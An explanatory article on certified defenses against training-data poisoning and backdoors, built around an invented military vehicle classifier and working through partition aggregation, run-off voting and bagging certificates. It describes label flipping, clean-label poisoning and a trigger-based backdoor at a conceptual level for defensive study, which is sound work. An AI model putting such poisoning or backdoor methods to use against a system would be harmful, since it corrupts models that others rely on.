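# Certified defenses against training-data poisoning and backdoors in contractor-supplied military AI models

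## What is training-data poisoning, and what does a certificate against it promise?

Engineers train a machine-learning classifier by gathering a large set of samples, labeling each one, and running a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Anyone who can change the samples or the labels can therefore change the model without touching its code. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

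A certified defense against poisoning is a training method that comes with a proof. The proof covers one input at a time and guarantees that the model's output for that input would stay the same under any tampering with up to a stated number of training samples. Armed forces that buy models from contractors have an interest in such a proof because other people handle the training data. Its value to them depends on the size of that number and on who did the tampering.

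In an invented example, an army orders a classifier that labels photographs of vehicles as tank, truck or bus. A collection firm supplies 50,000 photographs, and a labeling firm marks each one with the type of vehicle it shows. A third company, the model builder, trains the classifier on the labeled photographs and delivers it. The collection firm and the labeling firm are both data suppliers, and a hostile employee at either one, or an outsider who slips material into their sources, could poison the training set.

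### Ways to poison the vehicle data

The labeling firm's employee has the easiest job, because he only has to change the label on some photographs from "tank" to "truck", without altering the images. Each such change is a label flip. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) reported that an ordinary, undefended neural network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s did worse than random guessing once an adversary had flipped 4% of the training labels.

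Someone at the collection firm has no control over the labels but can still mount a clean-label attack. He makes small changes to some photographs that don't stop an honest labeler from labeling them correctly but still corrupt the training. Vassilev and colleagues consider this attack realistic wherever the attacker doesn't control the labeling. Their example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but the labels come from antivirus signatures.

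Attackers also differ in what they want. Some want to ruin the classifier's overall accuracy, which a buyer will usually catch in ordinary testing. Others use targeted poisoning, which changes the output only for a few chosen inputs, such as one type of truck. Vassilev and colleagues call such targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. In the army's case, an attacker with help at both data suppliers could add photographs of tanks with a white stripe on the turret and label them "bus". The classifier would pass every acceptance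 test that contains no striped tanks. Triggers can be ordinary physical objects. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a lane-detection system that misreads the lane markings when a traffic cone is in view.

Poisoning and backdoor attacks differ from evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the input at test time. For example, someone with no access to the training data could paint a camouflage pattern on a tank that makes an honestly trained classifier output "bus". In a backdoor attack that uses poisoned data, the attacker first poisons the training set and later puts the trigger in front of the camera. The model builder could also plant a backdoor directly, without poisoned photographs, and no proof about the training data addresses that.

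### Certified and empirical defenses

A defender's natural response to poisoning is to clean the data, either by deleting photographs that look unlike the others in their class or by training a detector on known attacks and rejecting whatever it flags. These defenses are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them is that they have withstood the attacks somebody tried. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) explains that this evidence is weak because the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that succeeds against known attacks may still fail against a new one. A follow-up paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), reported attacks that did break such defenses. Defenses against evasion have fared no better. Vassilev and colleagues recount that one team bypassed ten methods for detecting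 manipulated inputs and another circumvented thirteen published defenses. If a contractor reports that its filter caught every poisoned photograph in a trial, the army still doesn't know whether the filter would catch a new kind of attack.

A certificate makes a claim about all attacks up to a certain size, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Write T for the training set, x for the input, and g(T, x) for the output that the model gives on x after training on T. A certificate of radius r for the input x is a proof that

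g(U, x) = g(T, x) for every training set U that differs from T by at most r samples.

For an army model that labels a photograph "truck", the certificate means that tampering with up to r training samples cannot change that label. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the photograph in advance and aims the entire attack at it. The largest r for which the proof holds is the certified radius of that input. The main methods get their proofs by training many models on separate or randomly drawn parts of the data and taking a vote over their predictions.

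The function g includes the whole training procedure. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines robustness for the learning algorithm rather than for any single trained model, because different data would have produced a different model. A finished model file is therefore not enough to establish a certificate, which depends on the model builder having run the stated procedure on the stated data.

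Sosnin and colleagues describe certification methods as sound but incomplete, meaning that they never cover an attack that would succeed but may leave out some that would not. A small certified radius can therefore mean that the model is fragile or merely that the proof technique is crude. Some certificates also carry a chance of error. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) offers guarantees that hold with a probability the user can set as close to 1 as desired, whereas those in Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) hold with certainty.

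### Counting the attack

Levine and Feizi define the size of an attack as the number of samples inserted plus the number deleted. Altering a photograph or flipping its label counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the original sample and inserting a new one. A certified radius of 9 therefore covers up to nine inserted or deleted photographs, but only four altered or relabeled ones.

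This convention is common but not universal, so a careless comparison of two radii can easily be off by a factor of two. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) counts a replaced sample as one change. Gao and colleagues define separate classes of attacker for replacing samples, flipping labels, adding samples and removing samples, each with its own budget. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* adds up how far the attacker has moved the pixels across all training images, rather than counting samples.

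Levine and Feizi give a separate certificate for attackers who can only flip labels, and it counts each flip as one change. It can certify against more flips than the general certificate because it assumes the photographs themselves are trustworthy. A label-flip certificate therefore suits the army when it trusts the firm that collects the photographs but doubts the firm that labels them. A dishonest collection firm can add, drop and alter photographs, and only the general kind of certificate covers those changes.

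### A test set of ten images

Certified radii vary from input to input, so researchers summarize them over a test set. Suppose the army tries its classifier on ten photographs that it took and labeled itself, with these results:

| Test image | Output correct? | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 12 |
| 2 | yes | 9 |
| 3 | yes | 9 |
| 4 | yes | 7 |
| 5 | yes | 6 |
| 6 | yes | 4 |
| 7 | yes | 3 |
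| 8 | yes | 0 |
| 9 | no | 8 |
| 10 | no | 2 |

Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share of test images for which the output is correct and the certified radius is at least that size. At size 0 this is ordinary accuracy, 80%. At size 3, image 8 no longer counts, so certified accuracy is 70%. At size 6 only images 1 to 5 count, so it is 50%, and at size 7 it is 40%. The median certified radius is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least 50%, which here is 6. Levine and Feizi call this median certified robustness.

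Image 8 has a radius of 0, so there is no proof that the model's output for it would stay the same if even one photograph were planted in the training data. One planted photograph may or may not be enough to change that output.

Certified accuracy is also conservative because Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the full budget on every test image, with a different set of poisoned samples for each. A real attacker poisons the training set only once. Any single attack of size 6 would leave at least five of the army's ten outputs correct, and possibly all eight.

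### Unchanged does not mean correct

Image 9 has a radius of 8 and a wrong output, but the proof is still valid. A certificate guarantees that tampering within that radius did not change the output. As Rosenfeld puts it, if the output is wrong, "it would have been wrong anyways". If a model trained on the honest data would also have mistaken this tank for a bus, the certificate still holds.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, point out that a learner which ignores its training data and always answers "negative" qualifies for a certificate against attacks of any size. Similarly, a vehicle classifier that outputs "truck" for everything would have the largest possible radius on every photograph. This is why certified accuracy counts only correct outputs, and a buyer can learn very little from a radius quoted without an accuracy figure.

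Balcan and colleagues construct a guarantee of correctness, but it needs the extra assumption that the true rule for telling two classes apart belongs to a known family of candidate rules and labels all the honest data without error. If an attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the samples, the true rule disagrees with at most that fraction of the delivered data, so it must be one of the candidates with an error of η or less on that data. The learner can therefore guarantee that an answer is correct when all these candidates agree on it, but not when they disagree. Balcan and colleagues prove that no other learner could do essentially better, and they give an efficient algorithm for straight-line boundaries and well-behaved data. It is hard to see how a buyer could verify the assumption for photographs of vehicles. The defenses tested on neural networks offer only the weaker guarantee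 of an unchanged output.

### Certificates for data that may already be poisoned

The army never sees the honest training set and has, at best, the one its suppliers delivered. It can still have the radius computed on the delivered photographs, because the distance between two sets is the same in both directions. Levine and Feizi state their theorem as a step from a clean set to a poisoned one, but their proof requires only that the two sets differ by no more than the radius, whichever one is clean. If the radius for an image is 9, every training set within nine insertions and deletions of the delivered one leads to the same output for that image. If the honest set is among those, the poisoning did not change that output.

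The certificate is useful only if the number of poisoned samples is within its radius. That has to be established separately, because the calculation does not detect whether anyone poisoned the data or how many samples they affected. If the collection firm had planted 5,000 photographs, the classifier might well output "bus" for a striped tank with a radius of 9. The certificate would be valid but worthless, since the honest training set differs from the poisoned one by thousands of samples.

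Certified accuracy also requires a test set with labels the army can trust. If the suspect labeling firm also labeled the test photographs, the radius for each photograph is still valid, but the share of outputs counted as correct is unreliable.

### Guarantees about the average

The phrase "certified defense" also has an older meaning. Gao and colleagues credit Steinhardt, Koh and Liang with starting the study of certification against poisoning in 2017. That work certifies the average loss over all test inputs, where loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions.

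The defender first discards samples that lie too far from the center of their class, then trains on the rest. The attacker can add poisoned samples, up to a chosen fraction of the clean set, but cannot modify existing ones. If the dataset is large enough, the average loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training data. Adding the loss on the poisoned samples can only raise that training loss, since losses are never negative. The bound also relies on the assumption that the outlier filter does little damage to the clean data. An algorithm then searches for the poisoned samples that pass the filter and do the most harm to the best model the defender can fit. It alternates between finding the worst point for the current model and updating the model in response. This yields both an upper bound on the damage and a concrete attack that often comes close to that bound.

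The results depended heavily on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues certified that, with a filter that knew the true class centers and poisoned samples equal to 30% of the clean data, the error would stay below 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s and below 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. The same kind of filter failed on 25,000 IMDB reviews, where adding 750 poisoned reviews (3%) raised the error from 12% to 23%. A real defender would have to estimate the class centers from data that already contains the poisoned samples. Under that condition, the 30% attack raised the error on the digits to 40%, although attacks of up to 5% had only a limited effect.

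The bound needs the clean data as an input, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defenses at the design stage, not to vouch for a deployed system. It also requires a convex loss, which excludes deep neural networks. The more basic problem for the army is that the bound only limits average error. A classifier with a guaranteed error of at most 7% could still fail on every tank with a striped turret, as long as such tanks are rare. Some later work also certifies accuracy over a whole test set but not on any particular input, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) distinguishes it from single-input certificates for this reason. Rosenfeld prefers single-input certificates for sensitive individual decisions, such as those about loans and parole. Identifying the vehicle in one photograph as a tank or a bus seems to be a similar decision.

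## How does splitting the training data limit what poisoned samples can do?

Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's method, certifies individual outputs by limiting how much of the final model any one training sample can affect. An ordinary classifier learns from all 50,000 of the army's photographs, so a single poisoned one may influence everything it does. Under partition aggregation, the model builder instead trains (for example) 50 small classifiers on about 1,000 photographs each and lets them vote. Each photograph is used to train only one classifier, so a poisoned one can change at most one of the 50 votes.

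The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute a number from the content of each training sample with a fixed formula, called a hash function, and divide it by k, the number of parts. The remainder decides which part the sample goes to. Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values of the image, so with k = 50 an image whose pixels sum to 1,203,417 goes to part 17.
2. Train one base model on each part, using no other data.
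3. To classify a new input, run all k base models on it and output the class with the most votes. In a tie, output the class with the lower number.

Any deterministic hash function works, but the parts will be roughly equal in size only if it spreads samples over a range of numbers much larger than k. The function doesn't have to be secret, because the proof below holds even if an attacker who knows it brightens a few pixels to put a photograph in the part he chooses. The base models can be of any kind, including deep neural networks, because the proof depends only on their votes.

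### The certified radius and its proof

Let n_c be the number of base models that vote for class c on the input x, and let c be the winner. Levine and Feizi prove that the output on x stays the same under any combination of insertions and deletions up to

radius(x) = ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋

The outer brackets mean rounding down. The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower number than the winner and 0 otherwise. It accounts for the tie rule, since a lower-numbered rival needs only a tie to win.

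For the proof, let r be the radius, T the training set, and U any other training set that differs from T by at most r insertions and deletions.

- Each inserted or deleted sample belongs to exactly one part, because the hash depends only on the sample's own content. At most r of the k parts therefore differ between T and U.
- If a part is identical in T and U, training on it produces an identical base model, which casts the same vote on x. At most r votes therefore differ.
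- The winner loses at most r votes, and each rival gains at most r. The winner's lead over any rival shrinks by at most 2r.
- By the definition of r, the original lead over every rival was at least 2r, or at least 2r + 1 if the rival wins ties. Class c therefore still wins.

The formula divides by two because the most damaging change moves a vote straight from the winner to the runner-up. The argument holds regardless of what the photographs look like or how much computing power the attacker has.

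The proof depends on the number of parts that change, which can be much smaller than the number of poisoned samples. Exact copies of a photograph have the same hash and go to the same part, so an attacker who adds a thousand copies changes at most one vote. The radius doesn't account for this, because the army doesn't know which parts the poisoned samples are in and has to assume that a capable attacker put each one in a different part.

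### A vote of 31 to 12 to 7

Suppose the army's catalogue lists buses as class 1, trucks as class 3 and tanks as class 5. On one test photograph, 31 of the 50 base models vote for truck, 12 for tank and 7 for bus. Ties go to the class with the lower number. Tank would lose a tie with truck, so its term in the formula is 12. Bus would win one, so its term is 7 + 1 = 8. The larger term is 12, and (31 − 12) / 2 = 9.5, which rounds down to a radius of 9.

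| Votes moved from truck to tank | Truck | Tank | Bus | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 12 | 7 | truck |
| 9 | 22 | 21 | 7 | truck |
| 10 | 21 | 22 | 7 | tank |

The guarantee no longer holds once ten votes change, but ten planted photographs still might not fool the classifier. They would have to land in ten different parts of the training data whose models had voted for truck, and each would have to switch its model's vote to tank. Each model is trained on about a thousand photographs, so a single planted one may well be too weak to do this. The proof still assumes that one photograph can change a model's vote, because nobody knows how to rule that out for a neural network.

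The tie rule can reduce the radius by one sample. With 30 votes for truck, 12 for tank and 8 for bus, the radius is still 9, because moving nine votes from truck to tank produces a 21–21 tie, which truck wins. If bus had 12 votes and tank had 8, bus would win the tie and the radius would drop to 8.

An altered photograph still counts as two changes, because its new pixel sum may move it to another part and put a second vote at risk. This radius therefore covers only four altered photographs. But flipping a photograph's label can change only one vote, because Levine and Feizi's pixel sum ignores the label and the photograph stays in its part. With that hash function, the 31–12–7 vote would survive nine label flips.

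### What the training procedure has to guarantee

The first step of the proof fails if anything except the sample itself determines which part it goes into. Suppose the model builder assigned photographs in order of arrival, the first to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on. An attacker who inserted one photograph at the front of the delivery would push every later photograph into the next part. All 50 base models would then train on different data, and all 50 votes could change. A rule that depends on the total number of samples has the same flaw. Levine and Feizi also computed the hash from the original images, before any resizing, so that the certificate would apply to the data as delivered. One of their datasets contains traffic signs photographed at sizes from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, all of which they resized to 48 × 48 for training.

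The second step of the proof fails if retraining on an unchanged part can produce a different model. Ordinary training software starts the network from random values, shuffles the photographs and crops them at random. Levine and Feizi remove this randomness by sorting each part by pixel values before training and fixing the random seed, a number that determines all the random choices. Sorting also means an attacker gains nothing by changing the order in which samples arrive.

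Levine and Feizi give every part a different random seed, although the proof would work just as well with one seed for all. In their experiments with Deep Partition Aggregation, different seeds always made the combined vote more accurate on unpoisoned data. A vote corrects individual errors only when the base models err on different inputs, and models that share a seed seem to make more of the same mistakes. Levine and Feizi found this somewhat surprising because the models share no training data. One explanation they offer is that a shared seed crops the images in the same pattern for every model, which could bias them all in the same direction.

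The base models must also be completely isolated from one another, and this isolation is easy to break by accident. Training software usually rescales pixel values first, by subtracting the average brightness of the training images and dividing by the spread in brightness. If it computes those two constants from all 50,000 photographs, one very bright planted photograph slightly changes the input to all 50 models. Even a tiny change can flip a close decision, and the proof requires 49 of the models to be exactly the same as before. Levine and Feizi found this mistake in the published training code they were building on and corrected it by computing the constants separately for each part.

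Any other use of the whole training set breaks the proof in the same way. If the model builder chose the learning rate by trying several values on all the delivered photographs, a poisoned photograph could affect that choice and, through it, every base model. Levine and Feizi contrast their method, in which the base models are combined only by voting, with Federated Averaging, in which many computers train on separate data but periodically average their models' internal weights. Federated Averaging offers no guarantee against poisoning, and Levine and Feizi think one would be hard to derive because the relation between a deep network's weights and its output is so complicated.

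Processing each photograph on its own does not weaken the guarantee. Levine and Feizi tried histogram equalization, which evens out the brightness within a single image, on the traffic signs. It improved both accuracy and certified radii, most of all when the parts were small. They reason that a small part may contain no example of some sign in poor light, and that equalization makes the lighting matter less.

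### Why the radius cannot exceed half the number of parts

A unanimous vote (n_c = k) gives the defender the largest possible radius, which is k/2, or slightly less if a rival class wins ties. If 50 base models all vote for truck, the radius is 24, because moving 25 votes to bus would produce a tie that bus wins. If all 50 voted for bus, the radius would be 25, because bus has the lowest class number and so wins ties.

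The only way to raise this ceiling is to make more parts. To certify any output against 500 planted photographs, the army's model builder would need at least 1,000 parts, each with about 50 photographs, or some 17 of each type of vehicle. Base models trained on so little data make many errors, so their votes scatter over the classes and the winning class leads by a smaller share of the k votes. Past some point, increasing k lowers the typical certified radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi's median certified radius fell from 9 to 5 when they increased the number of parts from 50 to 250.

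### When only the labels are suspect

Levine and Feizi's separate certificate for label flips comes from a variant called Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation (SS-DPA). If the images are trustworthy, each base model can learn from all 50,000 photographs without labels, plus the labels in its own part. Many existing semi-supervised learning methods can do this.

A neural network first learns useful visual features from the whole set of unlabeled images. In one of Levine and Feizi's methods, it does this by learning to predict how each image has been rotated. This step happens only once, and all the base models share the result. Training every base model on the full set from scratch would make the total computation grow in proportion to k. Each base model then learns to classify images from those features, using the labels of its own part.

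SS-DPA also changes how images are assigned to parts, sorting them all by pixel values and dealing them out in turn. This works against label flipping because changing a label doesn't move an image in the sorted order, but it would fail against an attacker who can insert images. Dealing the images out also makes the parts almost equal in size, which helps because a model loses more accuracy from having ten samples too few than it gains from having ten too many. When Levine and Feizi compared the two rules for SS-DPA, sorting never gave a lower median radius than hashing and sometimes gave a higher one.

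A flipped label now affects only one base model, so the radius formula and the rest of the proof still apply, with the radius counted in label flips. The certified radii are larger because the base models are more accurate. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, a base model has only 50 labels to learn from. It was right 76% of the time under SS-DPA, against 23% when it saw only its own 50 images. The higher accuracy makes it practical to use many more parts, which increases the largest radius that can be certified.

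Levine and Feizi took this to its limit by giving each base model a single label in the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. An algorithm first sorted the unlabeled images into two clusters. Each base model then applied its label to every image in the same cluster as its labeled image, and the opposite label to every image in the other cluster. The vote therefore counts how many labels agree with each way of naming the two clusters, and an attacker has to flip almost half of all labels to overturn it. The certificate covered 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. It helps that 1s and 7s fall into two clusters almost by themselves, which trucks and tanks photographed from every angle presumably would not.

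All of this depends on nobody having tampered with the images. A single planted photograph can alter all 50 base models because it affects the features they share. It also shifts the sorted order, which moves other photographs into different parts. Going back to a hash would stop it from moving other photographs, but it would still affect the shared features.

A smaller condition of the theorem is that no image appears twice with different labels. Such duplicates could arise if two workers at the labeling firm labeled the same photograph differently. Levine and Feizi show that the method can handle these cases by treating all the labels of one image as a single item, so any change to them counts as one flip.

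### Finite Aggregation: reusing small parts

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every poisoned sample does the most damage possible, cutting the winning class's lead by two votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) presents a method that assumes a smaller loss for many of these samples.

Wang and colleagues' method splits the training set into k × d small parts instead of k, where d is a whole number that the model builder chooses. It then copies each part into d different training sets, chosen by a fixed rule, and trains one base model on each of the k × d overlapping sets. In their example, k = 3 and d = 3, so there are nine parts and nine base models, each trained on three parts. When d = 1, the method is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

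For the army, k = 50 and d = 16 would mean 800 small parts of about 62 photographs each. Every base model would train on 16 of them, or about 1,000 photographs, just as before. A poisoned photograph would reach 16 of the 800 models, which is the same 2% of the votes that it reached when there were 50 models. The gain comes from knowing which models share a small part and how they currently vote. Suppose truck is winning and the attacker wants tank. If he poisons one small part, he can at worst make all 16 of its models vote for tank, and the effect on truck's lead over tank is:

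- 2 for each of those models that now votes for truck
- 1 for each that now votes for bus, since tank gains a vote but truck loses none
- 0 for each that already votes for tank

The total is 32 only if all 16 models vote for truck. To certify a prediction against r changes, Wang and colleagues compute this total for every small part, add up the r largest totals and check that the sum does not exceed truck's lead over tank, or that lead minus one if tank wins ties. They repeat the check for every other rival class.

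The paper illustrates the difference with a vote on a picture of a cat. In Deep Partition Aggregation with six base models, three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned sample can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which leaves cat and dog tied at two. Finite Aggregation with d = 2 has twelve base models, and the votes split in the same proportions, with six for cat and two for each of the others. If the two models that share a small part of the training data never both vote for cat, one poisoned sample can remove only one cat vote while adding two dog votes, so cat still wins by five to four.

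If the votes on the army's truck split in the same proportions as the 31–12–7 vote, truck would get 496 votes, tank 192 and bus 112, a lead of 304 over tank. If the attacker could find enough small parts whose models all vote for truck, poisoning each one would cut that lead by 32, and the radius would be 9, as before. But the average cut over all 800 small parts is only about 22. If every small part cut the lead by that average, the radius would be 13. The true radius would lie between 9 and 13, depending on how the truck votes are distributed.

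In practice it tends to lie near the bottom of that range. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 16, the finer accounting enlarged the radius for 23% of the test images, by about one sample on average. The method doesn't raise the maximum radius. In a unanimous vote, poisoning any small part can reduce the margin by the full 2d, so the radius is at most k/2, the same as in Deep Partition Aggregation. The method also requires training d times as many base models. *Run-Off Election* reports about 3 hours of training for Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR-10 with k = 250, and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16 on the same graphics processor.

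### Run-Off Election: a second vote between the top two

*Run-Off Election* starts from the observation that a plain vote wastes information. A neural network gives every class a score and votes for the class with the highest. In the 31–12–7 example, seven base models voted for bus, but the output was likely to be truck or tank. Those seven models' scores also show which of the two each model scored higher, and a plain vote ignores this.

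The run-off method counts the votes as usual and keeps the two leading classes. In a second round, every base model votes for whichever of the two it gave the higher score, and the majority wins. The second round uses the same trained base models, so it requires no extra training.

*Run-Off Election* gives an example with seven base models, of which three vote for cat, two for dog, one for fox and one for horse. In a plain vote, one poisoned sample can make dog the winner by turning a cat vote into a dog vote. In a run-off between cat and dog, cat wins five to two because the fox and horse models both score cat above dog. The attacker then needs at least two poisoned samples, assuming cat wins ties.

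It takes more work to compute a radius, because the attacker has more ways to win. Suppose that of the seven bus models in the army's example, five score truck above tank and two score tank above truck. Truck then wins the run-off by 36 to 14. Suppose also that in a direct contest between truck and bus, truck would win by 39 to 11. An attacker who wants any output except truck has three options:

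- He can make tank win the run-off. Eleven moved votes give a 25–25 tie, which truck wins, so he needs 12.
- He can get bus into the run-off in place of tank and then make bus beat truck. Taking second place from tank needs only three moved votes, but beating truck in the run-off needs 14. Since one poisoned sample might serve both purposes, the calculation uses the larger number, 14.
- He can knock truck out in the first round by lifting both tank and bus above it. Tank has to make up 20 votes to pass truck and bus has to make up 24 to draw level. A vote moved from truck to one of them closes that gap by two and the other by one, so each poisoned sample closes at most three of the 44. He needs at least 15.

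The option that needs the fewest poisoned samples takes 12, so the certificate covers 11, compared with 9 for the plain vote on the same base models. Replacing tank with bus is a strange option because the attacker takes votes away from the runner-up. *Run-Off Election* finds the minimum number of poisoned samples needed to knock out the winner in the first round with a step-by-step calculation that tries both ways of using each sample.

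The increase from 9 to 11 depends on my two assumptions about the scores, and the method can also backfire.

If all seven bus models scored tank above truck, the run-off result would be only 31 to 19, and the radius would fall to 6. The second round helps when the leftover models tend to score the winner above the runner-up. That seems likely when the winner is the correct class, since a model that mistakes a truck for a bus may still score truck above tank. In the published tests, the run-off raised certified accuracy most at large attack sizes and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy in some settings. *Run-Off Election* attributes the loss to base models that are inaccurate on the input and now affect the result.

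The run-off also works with Finite Aggregation, but the smallest attack that knocks out the winner is harder to find when one sample reaches d models. *Run-Off Election* therefore calculates a safe underestimate of the attack's size. It adds the winner's leads over the two rivals and calculates the most that poisoning each small part of the data could take off the sum. Changing a model's vote can reduce the sum by up to 3 if the model voted for the winner, 0 if it voted for either rival, and 1 otherwise.

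An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested a simpler way to use extra computing power. The model builder trains d models with different random seeds on each of the k parts and averages their scores, so each part still casts one vote. Averaging makes that vote more reliable. A poisoned sample still affects only one part, so the original proof applies unchanged. Like Finite Aggregation, this method requires d times as much training. In the paper's tests, it generally reached higher certified accuracy than Finite Aggregation when both used the run-off.

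## How does bagging give a guarantee?

Bagging also takes a vote among many base models, but each model trains on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed part. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 as a general way to improve predictions. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging also limits the effect of poisoned samples.

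To fill each bag, the model builder draws k samples at random from the n training samples, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some samples end up in several bags and some in none. The builder trains one base model on each bag, and the models vote. The base models can be of any kind, and their training can be random, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation requires fixed random seeds.

### The share of clean bags

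The proof uses each class's vote share, which is the probability that a model trained on a freshly drawn bag outputs that class for the input x. Let p1 be the largest vote share and p2 the second largest.

Suppose an attacker replaces r of the n samples. A single draw misses all of the replaced samples with probability 1 − r/n. The k draws are independent, so an entire bag is clean with probability

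q = (1 − r/n)^k

Now imagine drawing the same positions from the honest set and from the poisoned one. Whenever the draws avoid the replaced positions, the two bags are identical and training on them leads to the same votes. Poisoning can therefore change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. At worst, all of these move from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the winner's lead by 2(1 − q). The output stays the same if

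p1 − p2 > 2(1 − q)

For handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues had n = 60,000 training images and mostly used bags of k = 30. If an attacker replaces r = 100 images, q is (1 − 100/60,000)^30, or about 0.951. About 95.1% of the bags are clean and 4.9% may contain a poisoned image, so a lead of 9.8 percentage points is enough. A class that wins by 55% to 45% would still win.

Any certificate requires more than half of the bags to be clean, which limits the bag size k to 415 when an attacker replaces 100 images. With k = 500, only 43% of the bags would be clean, and the proof could not rule out that the attack overturns a unanimous vote. Smaller bags are more likely to be clean, but a model trained on only 30 images makes more mistakes than one trained on 500. Jia and colleagues found that larger bags raised accuracy on unpoisoned data but made certified accuracy fall faster as the attack grew.

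### Insertions, deletions and tightness

The full theorem covers attackers who replace, delete or insert samples in any combination. It also contains two tiny rounding terms, which the table leaves out.

| The attacker only | Lead that the winner needs | With n = 60,000, k = 30, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| replaces samples | more than 2 − 2(1 − r/n)^k | 9.8 points |
| inserts samples | more than (1 + r/n)^k − 1 | 5.1 points |
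| deletes samples | more than 1 − (1 − r/n)^k | 4.9 points |

Deleting a photograph removes some bags that may have voted for the winner. It creates no new ones, because every bag drawn from the remaining photographs was possible before. Inserting a photograph creates new bags but leaves all the old ones possible. Replacing a photograph removes some bags and creates new ones. A mixed attack small enough to certify is never worse than pure replacement, and their curves coincided in the experiments.

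Jia and colleagues count a replaced sample as one change, whereas Levine and Feizi count it as two, which matters when comparing their certificates. Suppose the army's model builder draws bags of 1,000 from the 50,000 photographs, and the vote shares for one photograph are 62% truck, 24% tank and 14% bus, the same proportions as in the 31–12–7 vote. The bagging certificate would cover 10 replaced photographs, 16 inserted ones or 23 deleted ones. For 50 fixed parts, the numbers were 4, 9 and 9. Bagging's numbers are higher because the proof for fixed parts assumes the worst possible placement of the poisoned photographs, whereas bagging places them at random, so some bags contain several.

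The theorem gives the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any attack larger than this radius, Jia and colleagues construct a learning algorithm that has the same vote shares but whose winner loses or ties under an attack of that size. This artificial algorithm votes for the winner on every bag that contains a sample the attacker will replace, and for the runner-up on every bag that contains a replacement. A neural network is unlikely to behave like this, so the real classifier may well survive larger attacks. A proof that also used some knowledge of the learning algorithm could certify a larger radius.

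### Estimating the vote shares

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares, because there are too many possible bags. In the digits example, the number of bags is 144 digits long. Jia and colleagues instead train N base models, usually 1,000, and count their votes. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to get confidence bounds for a proportion, to compute a lower bound on p1 and an upper bound on p2 from the counts, and then put these bounds into the theorem. If the bounds overlap, the method abstains and certifies nothing for that input.

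With too few models, the vote shares can be too uncertain to certify a prediction. Suppose the army has 50 bagged models, of which 31 vote truck, 12 vote tank and 7 vote for something else, and it accepts an error probability of 0.1% for this photograph. Truck's true share could then be as low as about 37% and tank's as high as about 49%, so the method abstains. With 1,000 models that split in the same proportions, truck's guaranteed lead is about 28 percentage points and the certificate covers 7 replaced photographs. If the shares were known exactly, it would cover 10.

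The bagging certificate describes the vote over all possible bags, but the trained models are only a random sample of that vote, so the certificate can be wrong. An unlucky draw of bags may overstate the winning class's lead, which makes the computed radius too large. Deep Partition Aggregation doesn't have this risk because its certificate covers the vote of the models actually trained.

The risk grows when many inputs rely on the same sample of models. If each of 10,000 certificates had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, we would expect about ten wrong ones. Jia and colleagues therefore divide the 0.1% by the number of test inputs, so each certificate has a one in ten million chance of error. The chance that any of the 10,000 radii is too large is then at most 0.1%. This correction reduces the radius only slightly. In the digits example, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would give a radius of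 1,334 for a single image and 1,300 if the same models were used for 10,000 images.

However, the guarantee covers a fixed number of inputs. A classifier in the field would keep receiving new photographs, so the army would have to decide in advance how many certificates the 0.1% should cover. The 0.1% also assumes an honest random draw. A model builder would invalidate it by drawing new bags until the results looked good, or by letting a data supplier predict the draw. A supplier who could predict the draw could put his poisoned photographs in the positions that the most bags would use.

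### One attack against many inputs

Certified accuracy is conservative because it assumes a different attack on every test input, although a real attacker poisons the training set only once. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates a collective certificate, which is the number of predictions a single attack can change at the same time.

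They illustrate the difference with three base models, three test images and an attacker who can take over one model. Each prediction wins by two votes to one, with a different model in the minority each time. No prediction is safe on its own, because the attacker could take over one of the two models in its majority. But if he takes over model 1, he cannot change the prediction for the image on which model 1 already votes against the winner, and the same is true of the other two models. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one of the three predictions stays the same, whichever model he takes over.

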